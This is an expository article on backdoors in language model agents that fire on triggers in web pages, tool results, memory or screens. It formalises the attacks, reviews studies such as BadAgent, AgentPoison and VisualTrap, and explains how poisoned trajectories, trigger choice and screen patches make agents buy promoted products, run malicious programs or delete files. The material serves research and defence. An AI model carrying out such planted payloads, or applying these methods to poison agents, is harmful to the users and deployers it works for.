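# Backdoors in language model agents triggered by what the agent observes

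## Agents, observations and backdoors

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular sign, the trigger, is in the model's input. A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result. An agent with a backdoor shops, browses or edits files normally until it encounters the trigger in a web page, a file or a screen. It then carries out actions that an attacker chose while the model was in training. Researchers have built such agents in the laboratory since 2024. Hidden triggers had not turned up outside the laboratory by January 2026, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

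Research on backdoors predates chat models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit whenever the sign had a certain sticker on it, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 percent. They assumed an attacker who trains models for customers, so the backdoored model has to pass the customer's own accuracy test. Retraining the classifier on Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor. Similar attacks on language models followed, and in 2024 *Sleeper Agents* extended them to modern assistants, with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. *Sleeper Agents* reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models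 to recognise their trigger better. These backdoors produce a label or a piece of text, which a person or another program may or may not act on. An agent's output goes straight to a program that executes it, often with no human reader in between, so a backdoor can make a purchase or delete a file. Whatever the action changes then becomes part of what the model reads next.

The damage depends on that program, the harness, which gives the model its tools and executes the tool calls it writes. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the same hidden rule may produce only odd text in a chat window and fail in a read-only sandbox, but destroy data where the harness grants a command line and cloud credentials.

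### A shopping agent, with and without a trigger

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. Some of the first experiments on agent backdoors later used it. One of its requests is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

In a normal run, the model first writes a thought, such as a plan to look for waterproof sneakers in those colours, and then an action, in this case a search query. The harness runs the search and returns a page of results as text. This page is an observation, as is anything else the environment returns to the agent. In a second thought, the model compares the products. It then picks one, and the harness returns that product's page. The model may open the detailed description to check that the shoe is waterproof, go back, select the colour and press the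 button to buy. The full record of the request, thoughts, actions and observations is called the run's trajectory.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that the environment $O$ returns. The model $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. It draws each new thought and action from a distribution that depends on the request and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations, so a line on the results page at step one can still affect the purchase at step six.

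A model with a backdoor, given the same request, starts with the same thought and search query. This time the results include sneakers from a brand that the attacker wants to promote, which triggers the backdoor. In its next thought, the agent settles on that brand, and it buys the shoe without comparing it with better ones. If the brand had been missing from the results, the agent would have behaved normally throughout. Yang and colleagues trained a real model to behave this way.

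Such a run may barely stand out in WebShop's scores. The score is the share of the request's conditions that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor for the right type of product. The sneaker request has four conditions: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. If the promoted shoe meets all but the first, the run scores 0.75 instead of 1, which an agent without a backdoor might also get by making a mistake. The page contains no suspicious sentence, and no tool reports an error.

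### Terms and measures

The payload is whatever the model does once the trigger has appeared, which in this example is the biased purchase. It can be one action, a long series of actions, or a changed reasoning step that leaves the final answer correct.

The poison rate is the share of the training data that carries the backdoor. It is hard to interpret without knowing which data are counted and how many examples they contain. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, fifty poisoned shopping trajectories made up 12.5 percent of the shopping data but 2.6 percent of the whole training set. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) poisoned half of their fine-tuning data, which came to no more than 500 examples.

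The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the agent carries out the payload. Studies differ on what counts as carrying it out. Yang and colleagues require the agent's thoughts and actions to show the planted behaviour, while Wang and colleagues look for the harmful operation itself. If an agent without a backdoor might also do something similar to the payload, the rate needs a baseline. For example, such an agent will sometimes buy the promoted brand because the product suits the request, and a clean model scored 9 percent on the measure that Yang and colleagues used.

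The false-trigger rate is the share of runs without the full trigger in which the payload appears anyway. If a trigger requires two words, a run with only one of them is a harder test than a run with neither. Back-Reveal, an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, used combinations of two or three ordinary words and had a false-positive rate below 0.3 percent. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still misfire up to 30 times daily, and someone might notice. Wang and colleagues found no misfires on clean inputs, but their test sets were small. They held back a tenth of the data for testing, which for operating-system tasks is about twenty trajectories, and zero misfires in twenty runs is compatible with a true rate above 10 percent.

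### How training on trajectories puts a backdoor in

A developer can fine-tune a model to be a better shopping agent by training it to reproduce trajectories of successful runs. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled a collection of such trajectories, AgentInstruct, which both of these backdoor studies later poisoned. The runs covered six kinds of task, mostly with GPT-4 as the agent, and included a written thought for every action. The team kept only runs with a perfect score, or at least two thirds in the hardest task. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions, including 351 from WebShop.

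During training the model receives the whole trajectory as input. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covers only the parts that the model would have to write itself:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

The trajectory is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $A$ is the set of positions that hold thoughts and actions. Web pages and tool results are not in $A$, so the model is not trained to predict them, but they are part of $y_{<i}$, the tokens before position $i$, and serve as context for the next action. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, explains that a model that learns to predict tool results will start to invent them instead of calling the tool.

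The rule has exceptions. For command-line tasks, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, included the observations in the loss, where they made up about 45 percent of the tokens. This made little difference at first. After a further round of reinforcement learning, their smaller model solved 7.2 percent of a benchmark's tasks at the first attempt, against 5.6 percent with the standard loss. Their work does not concern backdoors, but it means one cannot assume that every agent's training used observations only as context.

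The standard arrangement is convenient for an attacker because a poisoned trajectory can leave the user's request and the shop's results page unchanged. Only the thoughts and actions after the brand appears have to change. Training then raises the probability of the biased purchase given that page, just as it raises the probability of a careful comparison given other pages. The clean trajectories in the mix teach the model to behave well when the brand is absent. The model never has to learn to write the trigger. Filtering by score may not catch the poison, because a run in which the promoted shoe happens to meet every condition gets a full score.

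### Backdoors, prompt injections and poisoned memory

An agent can buy the wrong shoe without having a backdoor. The results page may have contained an instruction to buy it, which is a prompt injection, or the agent may have retrieved a falsified record of an earlier purchase. A backdoor, a prompt injection and a falsified record can all leave the same log of tool calls, but each requires something different of the attacker and needs a different fix.

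| | What the attacker must control | Must the planted text state an instruction? | Does replacing the model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Training data, the training process, or the model file the victim downloads | No, the trigger can be an innocent word or product | Yes, if the new model does not derive from the old one |
| Prompt injection | Some content that the agent will read | Yes | No, though models differ in how often they obey |
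| Poisoned memory or retrieval data | Some entries in the agent's store of records | No, worked examples are enough | No, the owner has to clean or rebuild the store |

The attacker does most of the work of a backdoor attack before the victim runs the agent. Wang and colleagues describe two routes, in which the victim either uses a published model as it is or fine-tunes it first. In both cases, clearing the conversation or the agent's memory doesn't remove the backdoor, because it is stored in the model's weights.

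A prompt injection works on a model that nobody has tampered with, so the page has to supply the whole malicious request. A filter can look for that request, and the attack normally ends when the page leaves the agent's context. Using a better model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a US government evaluation that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37 percent of the applicable runs, while configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4 percent.

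*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attack on agent memory. Many agents store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new request. To judge similarity, an embedder turns each text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and the agent retrieves the entries nearest to the request. The attack adds a few malicious examples to the store, each containing a trigger phrase. This phrase, found by computer search, moves any request containing it into a region of the space far from ordinary requests. The request then lands near the malicious examples, so the agent retrieves them and the model imitates what they show, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. When a request lacks the phrase, the agent retrieves ordinary examples.

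This attack needs no training, but it does need partial write access to the store and a way to get the trigger phrase into the user's request. The attackers used the victim's embedder to find the phrase, although phrases found with one embedder often worked with others.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. On average, the agent fetched only malicious examples in 81 percent of triggered requests, and the intended harm followed in 63 percent. The headline success rate of over 80 percent is the first of these figures, but only the second measures harm to the victim. The stated poison rate of below 0.1 percent is correct for the driving agent (20 of 23,000 records) and the question-answering agent (4 of 10,000), but the medical agent had 2 poisoned records among about 700, which is nearly 0.3 percent. With the same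 type of retrieval, the attack on the medical agent reached its final goal 58 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 66 percent with Llama 3, so changing the model would have been a poor remedy.

Injected text can end up in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies attackers who can alter a tool result but cannot access the memory system. At the end of a session, the agent's software saves the parts of the trajectory it selects as useful. These may include the planted text, which a later session can then retrieve. By then the original page may no longer exist. Malicious rules can also sit in the harness, for example in a plugin or a startup file, where replacing the model or clearing the memory does not remove them. To find the source, an investigator would have to replace one part at a time and see when the behaviour stops.

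### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues distinguish active attacks, in which the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input, from passive ones, in which the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page. Active attacks require access to the victim's agent, but in a passive attack the attacker only has to publish the trigger and wait for the agent to find it.

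In the shopping example, the attacker does not have to do anything to trigger the backdoor. The shop lists the brand because it sells it, and a customer who has never heard of the backdoor triggers it by asking for sneakers. Yang and colleagues consider this a main difference from earlier backdoors in language models, where the attacker usually had to supply a secret trigger themselves. Third parties can also trigger a backdoor on purpose. Matsuoka notes that someone who had no part in planting it may discover the trigger or get it from others, so the backdoor's owner cannot count on being the only one able to use it.

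Sometimes the trigger is a fact about the agent's environment, so nobody has to send the agent anything. Matsuoka lists dates, the user's language or organisation, access to a particular tool or set of permissions, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. A developer who tests the model in a plain chat window would encounter few of these.

An attacker choosing a trigger faces a trade-off. A rare phrase is unlikely to come up in testing, but someone has to put it where the agent will observe it. A popular brand comes up without being planted, but it does so as often in the developer's tests as in customers' searches. Even then, the tester may not notice the backdoor, because an agent buying a popular shoe looks normal.

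## Formal definitions: where the trigger sits and which step is corrupted

Yang and colleagues classify backdoors in agents by where the trigger appears and which of the agent's steps it changes. They start from the loop equation given earlier, where $q$ is the request and $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker assembles a set $D^*$ of poisoned trajectories and looks for weights $\theta$ that make the model likely to reproduce them:

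$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\,ta^*)\sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\ ta_{<i}^*,\ o_{<i}^*)\right]$$

Stars mark items from a poisoned trajectory, which has $N$ steps, the last containing the final answer. Each factor is the probability that the model produces the poisoned thought and action at step $i$, given the request and all earlier steps. Their product is the probability that the model produces all the thoughts and actions in the trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this probability over $D^*$. The observations $o$ appear only after the conditioning bar, as context.

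In practice, fine-tuning raises the logarithm of this product, which is a sum over steps. This is the same as lowering the ordinary training loss on poisoned data, so the attacker needs no special algorithm. The formula has no term for behaving well on clean requests; the model learns to do that from the benign trajectories in the training data. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, includes a separate condition that the fine-tuned model must act approximately like the original on clean inputs.

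### Three kinds of attack

Let $h_i$ stand for all thoughts, actions and observations before step $i$, and let a hat mark anything the attacker has changed. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. The agent takes $j$ normal steps and then switches to the payload, so the product splits in two:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i\mid \hat q,\ h_i)\ \prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid \hat q,\ h_i)$$

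If $j=0$, the very first thought is corrupted. For example, a shopping agent decides at once to search only for the attacker's brand. If $j$ is larger, the agent behaves normally until a later step. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent that has to delete one file lists the directory and enters it as usual, then decides to delete everything there. Corrupted steps also affect what the agent sees later, since a search for one brand returns a page with only that brand on it. Yang and colleagues do not count such pages as poison, because they are correct results for the search.

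In an observation attack, the trigger is in $o_j$, something the environment returned after step $j$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i\mid q,\ h_i)\ \prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\ h_i),\qquad j\geq 1$$

The request is now written without a hat because the trigger is in an observation, and the attacker has no reason to change the user's text. The condition $j\geq 1$ follows from the order of events. At step one the agent has not acted yet, so the environment has returned nothing. The model therefore draws $ta_1$ from $\pi_\theta(ta_1\mid q)$ alone. The first observation that could contain the trigger is $o_1$, and the first step it could corrupt is $ta_2$.

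This condition depends on how the harness works. Some harnesses show the agent a web page, a list of tool descriptions or the contents of its memory before it acts. A trigger in any of these could corrupt the first step. In Yang and colleagues' notation, the trigger would then have to count as part of the request, even though the user never typed it.

In a thought attack, the intermediate steps change but the final answer $ta_N$ stays correct:

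$$\pi_\theta(ta_N\mid q,\ h_N)\ \prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\ h_i)$$

The example of a Thought-Attack is an agent that always uses one particular translation tool and ignores the others. For convenience, Yang and colleagues put a hat on every intermediate step to mark it as changed, but they note that in practice only some steps may change. The name "Thought-Attack" is a little misleading, because calling a tool is an action. If the attacker runs the tool, a single call lets them read the user's text, even if the translation is good.

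| | User's request | Earliest corrupted step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack | Contains the trigger | First | Changed |
| Observation attack | Unchanged | Second | Changed |
| Thought attack | Unchanged | First | Unchanged |

The scheme first divides attacks by whether the final answer changes, then divides only one of the two groups by where the trigger is. Some attacks therefore fit two categories. Syros and colleagues describe an interleaving payload, a malicious tool call that the agent makes while completing the user's task normally. Their trigger arrives in a tool result, as in an observation attack, but the final reply can be correct, as in a thought attack. It is clearer to treat the trigger's location and the corrupted step as independent properties.

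The trigger's location is also less exact in practice than in the formulas. In the shopping experiments, Yang and colleagues built the poisoned trajectories for the observation attack from requests for sneakers, so the model could have learned to react to the brand alone or only to the brand on a page of sneakers. A trigger can also be wider than the attacker intended. Their query-attack models misfired on one or two of 200 clean requests, in which the user had asked for shoes rather than sneakers, the intended trigger.

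### A policy with a switch

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, use a simpler definition:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\[2pt] \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $o$ is the observation and $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the attack. A single network follows a malicious policy $\pi^\dagger$ if the observation contains the trigger and a normal policy $\pi^\star$ if it does not. Because Boisvert and colleagues count the user's instructions as part of the observation and start trajectories with an observation, their definition does not separate query attacks from observation attacks, and it allows observation attacks to affect the first step.

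The definition is convenient for experiments that pair one trigger with one malicious action, but it leaves out the history of the run. Read literally, it means an agent goes back to normal once it leaves the page with the trigger and opens another. In a real run, the first page usually stays in the context, along with the agent's thoughts and actions in response. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this by adding every plan, retrieved record and tool result to the context of the next step. Letting $o$ stand for the whole context would account for this history, but then the backdoor would stay active until the trigger left the context, and real triggers do not always last that long. In the paper's tests with a GPT model, triggers persisted in 44 percent of attacks on planning, 60 percent of attacks through tools and 78 percent of attacks on memory. These attacks altered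 the agent's inputs but not its weights, so the figures may differ for trained backdoors.

The switch also cannot represent order or partial triggers. If a backdoor needs two signs in sequence, an agent that has seen only the second should behave differently from one that has seen both. In the backdoor trained in *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a broken sequence produces a third behaviour, in which the agent takes a step back towards its proper task. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the next action depend on a stored state as well as the current observation.

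Matsuoka keeps the two cases but replaces "the trigger is in the observation" with any yes-or-no condition on the conversation, the environment, the agent's memory and the state of the harness. This can cover order and history if the condition can refer to them. Testing pages one at a time is therefore not enough, since a page might do nothing until the agent has read another one.

### How small failures add up

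The product in the attacker's objective has a practical consequence for long payloads. Suppose a payload takes five steps and the model carries out each of them with probability 0.97. If the steps are independent, the whole payload succeeds with probability

$$0.97^5\approx 0.859$$

or about 86 percent. A payload of twenty such steps would succeed only 54 percent of the time. To succeed in 97 percent of runs, a five-step payload would need about 99.4 percent at each step. An attack success rate per step and one per run are therefore very different figures, and a study has to state which it reports.

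Misfires add up in the same way. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of a false trigger on each page and reads fifty pages in a run, the chance of at least one misfire is about 4.9 percent, again assuming independence.

Each factor in the objective's product is already conditional on the earlier steps, so the product does not assume independence. Replacing all the factors with one average success rate introduces that assumption. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds in 97 of 100 runs. The number of complete successes can range from 85, if every failure falls in a different run, to 97, if the same three runs fail at every step. Assuming independence gives about 86 percent, which is close to the bottom of this range.

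Failures are likely to cluster, for several reasons. Whether the model detects the trigger may decide all five steps at once. After the first malicious step, the model's own thoughts are in its context and may make the second more likely. A harness that refuses a permission can block several steps together.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. Dai and colleagues tested an attack spread over five sessions, with three rounds of 100 triggered runs for each model. With Llama-3.1-8B, every run was still on the planned course after the second session, but only 84.7 percent were after the third and 82.7 percent at the end. A constant rate of 96.3 percent per session would give the same final result but hide that nearly all the losses came in the third session. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest loss came in the last session. Some runs also reached the attacker's goal after straying from the planned course.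 Counting these raised the success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, so multiplying the success rates of the planned steps can understate the harm.

### Does a thought attack have a trigger?

In the formula for a thought attack, the first corrupted step depends only on the request $q$, which has no hat because the attacker has planted nothing in it. The environment has not returned anything yet, so the trigger must be part of an ordinary request.

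Yang and colleagues' experiment matches the formula. They used ToolBench, a collection of tool-use trajectories, in which three tools could handle translation. They trained on 80 translation trajectories and varied the share that used the target tool, up to 100 percent. They poisoned the data by choosing which existing trajectories to include, so no single trajectory had to contain anything malicious. The agent was meant to prefer the target tool for every translation request, from any user.

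One can read this as a backdoor whose trigger is a topic. The agent behaves in the planted way on translation requests and normally on requests about films or maps. Yang and colleagues say that an agent's trigger can be a common phrase or a general goal, and there are precedents in work on chat models. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) replaces the hidden sign with a "trigger scenario", which the poisoned data never describe explicitly. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes negatively whenever a prompt concerns a certain political figure. On this reading it doesn't matter that the trigger is common, since an attacker who wants to see as many users' texts as possible would want a common one.

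The other reading is that the agent has a bias, which someone planted by poisoning its training data. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish backdoors, where the attacker alters inputs when the model is in use, from attacks that make a model fail on a natural group of inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists the second kind under targeted poisoning and keeps "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger pattern. The definitions that Syros and colleagues use lead to the same conclusion. In slightly simplified notation, they are

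$$\text{ASR}=\Pr[f(\tau(x))=y^\dagger],\qquad \text{FTR}=\Pr[f(x)=y^\dagger]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean input, $\tau$ the operation that inserts the trigger and $y^\dagger$ the payload. For a translation request there is nothing to insert, so $\tau(x)=x$ and the attack success rate equals the false-trigger rate. One could measure false triggers on requests about films instead, but a low rate there would prove little, since hardly any agent would call a translator to look up a film.

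Models that nobody has attacked show similar preferences. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models groups of five interchangeable tools. To use all five equally, the models would have had to switch 25 to 37 percent of their choices to other providers, depending on the model. Further training on text about a single provider strengthened the preference for it, which is close to what the thought attack does on purpose. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attack's method could also be used to build personalised agents.

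The baseline for a thought attack should therefore come from an ordinary model. With three suitable tools, an agent with no preference would choose the target a third of the time. The clean model in the experiment had trained on 80 translation trajectories that all used the other two tools, so it had learned to avoid the target. Comparing the attacked model with this clean model overstates how much the attack would change an ordinary agent's choices.

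However, the strict definition of a backdoor would exclude the sneaker example as well as thought attacks, because nobody alters the shop's page and so Jagielski and colleagues' condition isn't met. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) is stricter still and describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without further assumptions, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. They built an image classifier in which an ordinary hat worked as a trigger for "cat", and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could mislead a classifier trained on unaltered data.

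A practical test for a trigger is whether it can be added or removed without changing the user's task. The observation attack passes, since the same request for sneakers can return a page with or without the brand. The thought attack that Yang and colleagues ran fails, because removing translation from a translation request changes the task. "Planted bias" describes that experiment better than "backdoor". An agent that used the attacker's translator only when a document named a certain company would have the same corrupted step as in their experiment, but it would have a backdoor on either reading.

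A developer can detect a standing preference by counting tool choices on ordinary requests, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, but cannot tell from the counts whether anyone planted it. Blankenstein and colleagues reduced such preferences by selecting the tools that suit a request and then choosing among them at random.

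## Fine-tuning experiments with triggers in pages, tool results and screens

### Search results compared with requests

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model learns to react to a trigger in search results as readily as to one in the user's request. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, on AgentInstruct plus up to 50 poisoned shopping trajectories. In the observation attack, which is the sneaker example described earlier, the trigger was the brand appearing in the search results. In the query attack, the trigger was the word "sneakers" in the request, and it made the agent add the brand's name to its first search.

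They trained a separate model for each amount of poison and gave each one 100 test requests. These are the attack success rates:

| Poisoned trajectories | Share of shopping data | Query attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

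The 78 percent success rate applies only to searches that return the brand. Yang and colleagues chose test requests for the observation attack so that a normal search would return sneakers from that brand, since otherwise the attack could not succeed. They also meant to leave out requests for which a clean model would pick the brand anyway, but the clean model did so in 9 percent of runs. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of about 70 percentage points. With 100 test runs, the 78 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

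The backdoored agent's purchases matched the requests less well than the clean agent's. On WebShop's score, out of 100, the clean model averaged 64 and the backdoored one 40. Yang and colleagues also trained a clean model on 50 extra benign trajectories, which used the same requests as the poisoned ones. It scored 55, so the backdoor accounts for only about 15 points of the drop. They give two reasons for the lower scores. The brand may have nothing in the right size or colour, in which case the agent clicks back and forth until it runs out of steps. When it does buy, it has passed over better shoes from other brands. Even so, the backdoored agent completed 89 percent of its tasks and the clean one 86 percent, so a developer who counted only completed purchases would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

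### Are observation triggers harder to learn?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model finds it harder to pick up a trigger in an observation than one in the user's query, but that the observation attack disturbs normal behaviour less. Their explanation is that the query attack trains the agent to change its first thought, and some of this change may carry over to unrelated tasks. Since every later step builds on the first, the whole run can go wrong. In the observation attack, the first thought is normal in every training example, so runs on other tasks still start in the right direction.

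The paper does not explain in the same detail why the observation attack has a lower success rate. One possible reason is that a request is a sentence or two long and always comes at the start, while a brand name on a results page is a few words among dozens of products. The payloads also differ. In the query attack, the agent only has to add a word to a search, which then returns a page full of the target brand. In the observation attack, it has to pass over better products that it can see. The 22-point gap therefore reflects both the trigger's location and the payload's difficulty, and separating them would take an experiment with one payload and two trigger locations.

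The evidence on side effects is weaker than the evidence on success. With 50 poisoned trajectories, the observation model did better than the query model at ordinary shopping (65 against 61), database tasks and questions about a knowledge graph. It did slightly worse on operating-system and web tasks, and the two tied on household tasks. In another test, Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 ordinary conversations to the training data, which reduced the poison to 0.9 percent of the total. The attacks then succeeded in 99 percent of runs with the trigger in the request and 64 percent with the trigger in the results. The score on ordinary shopping fell from 53 to 44 in both cases, so the observation attack had no advantage there.

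When the trigger was widened so that the planted preference covered the brand's shirts, boots and other goods as well as sneakers, success fell to 68 percent for the query attack and 61 percent for the observation attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to clean trajectories in the training data in which customers asked for similar goods and the agent bought other brands. An attacker who wants a common trigger therefore has to outweigh the effect of clean examples that contain it. Yang and colleagues measured false triggers only for the query attack, so how often the observation attack misfires is unknown.

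### BadAgent and conspicuous triggers

Wang and colleagues reached higher success rates with triggers in observations, but they used more conspicuous triggers and much more poisoned data. They tested three kinds of task from AgentInstruct. On operating-system tasks, they used an active attack, in which the attacker added a phrase to the request and the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program before starting the task. The other two attacks were passive. In web navigation, the trigger was a button in the page's code that a human visitor could not see, and the agent clicked it. In shopping tasks, the trigger was a particular product, which the agent bought instead of what the customer wanted.

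The models were ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them with AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which use fewer computing resources than retraining all the weights because they train only a small set of additional ones. Across the six combinations of model and method, the attacks succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of triggered runs on operating-system tasks, 91 to 100 percent in web navigation and 94 to 100 percent in the shop. The original models never carried out the payload. The test set for operating-system tasks was so small that the difference between 85 and 95 percent may come down to two runs.

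These triggers were easy to recognise. In the paper's shopping example, the planted product costs 10,000 dollars and appears in a search for an earpiece under 130 dollars. A popular brand of sneakers looks like any other search result and also appears in clean training data. A customer would notice a 10,000-dollar purchase sooner than a slightly unsuitable pair of shoes. The poison rate of 50 percent was also four times the highest rate in the shopping experiments by Yang and colleagues.

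Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, using ChatGLM3-6B. At a poison rate of 20 percent, QLoRA still gave 100 percent success on all three tasks, while AdaLoRA gave 91 percent in web navigation, 86 percent in the shop and only 35 percent on operating-system tasks. These results are hard to compare with the main experiment. According to the text, the main experiment used 50 percent poison, but its figures are the same as those in the row for 100 percent, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

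The 35 percent result came from the only attack with its trigger in the request, which should have been the easiest to learn if observation triggers were always harder. But its payload was a whole command, while the other two attacks needed only a click on something already on the page. The two studies suggest that how easily a model learns a backdoor depends on how conspicuous the trigger is, what the payload requires and how the attacker trains the model. They do not show that putting the trigger in an observation makes a backdoor much harder to learn.

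The active attack also disturbed the user's task more. Wang and colleagues measured how often the agent took the correct steps, leaving aside the malicious ones. On operating-system tasks, it did so 37 to 69 percent of the time with the trigger and 61 to 72 percent without it. In the shop, the rate stayed above 90 percent, but the steps counted as correct in a triggered run led to the attacker's product.

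### Comparing the stages of the loop

Feng and colleagues compare three stages of an agent's loop at which an attacker can interfere: planning, memory and tool use. They ran seven published attacks on agents for question answering, coding, driving and web use. On the first three tasks they tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The average success rates by model family are:

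| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

The figures given earlier for how often triggers persisted are in the GPT row. They are averages of attack success and do not measure how long a trigger stays active, although the abstract describes them as measuring persistence.

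Memory attacks had the highest average success rate in four of the five families. Feng and colleagues attribute this to agents repeatedly placing the poisoned records they retrieve in their context. But the averages depend heavily on which attacks and tasks they include. On the coding task with GPT-5-mini, one attack on the tool stage succeeded in 79 percent of runs and another in 4 percent. The averages also leave out the web agent. The planning attack succeeded in 97 percent of web runs with Claude, compared with 1 to 17 percent on the other tasks, while the memory and tool attacks never worked there. Including the web agent raises Claude's planning average from 10 to 32 percent and lowers its memory average from 55 to 41 percent.

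Most of these attacks change the agent's inputs, not its weights. Feng and colleagues wrapped one part of the agent in additional code that changes the plan, the retrieved records or the tool results while the agent runs. They used the same method on proprietary models, whose weights they could not edit. The experiments therefore measure how readily an unmodified model follows planted content, which makes them tests of prompt injection and poisoned memory. Feng and colleagues call the attacks backdoors because they attribute the hidden behaviour to the whole agent, not just to the model.

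BadAgent is the exception because it is designed to rely on altered weights. Feng and colleagues tested it only on open models, where it succeeded in 7 to 27 percent of runs, compared with at least 85 percent in the original experiments. They describe all seven attacks, including BadAgent, as changes made at run time. If they did not fine-tune the models, the low rates are unsurprising, because a trigger should have little effect on a model that never learned to respond to it.

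The comparison therefore cannot show whether a backdoor in the weights works better with its trigger in memory or in a tool result. Testing this would require training the same payload into copies of one model and changing only where the trigger appears. The finding that good task performance is no sign of safety probably does apply to backdoors in the weights. In one memory attack on the GPT-5-mini coding agent, 91 percent of triggered runs included the destructive operation. The agent still solved 86 percent of its tasks in those runs, compared with 82 percent without an attack.

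### Redirecting clicks on a screen

Many agents work from screenshots and have to find a button before they can press it. This ability is called visual grounding. A grounding model receives a screenshot and a description of an element, such as "the search field", and returns the element's coordinates. Some agents use one model for both planning and grounding, while others have a separate planner that passes descriptions to a grounding model.

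Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, attacked the grounding step. Their trigger is a small patch of random noise on the screen. If $f$ is the grounding model, $I$ the screenshot, $D$ the description and $C$ the correct location, the backdoored model is meant to satisfy

$$f(I, D)=C,\qquad f(I\oplus\delta,\ D)=C_\delta\ \text{ for every } D$$

where $I\oplus\delta$ is the screenshot with the patch added and $C_\delta$ is the patch's location. Whatever the agent is looking for, the model points to the patch.

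The attacker can therefore choose the agent's action after training, by choosing where to place the patch. A patch on an "accept cookies" button makes the agent accept cookies, and a patch on an advertisement makes it open the advertisement. The trigger could be part of a product picture, a profile photo or a video thumbnail, which outsiders can upload to other people's websites. A separate planner offers no protection, because the click will still land in the wrong place even if the planner's instructions are correct.

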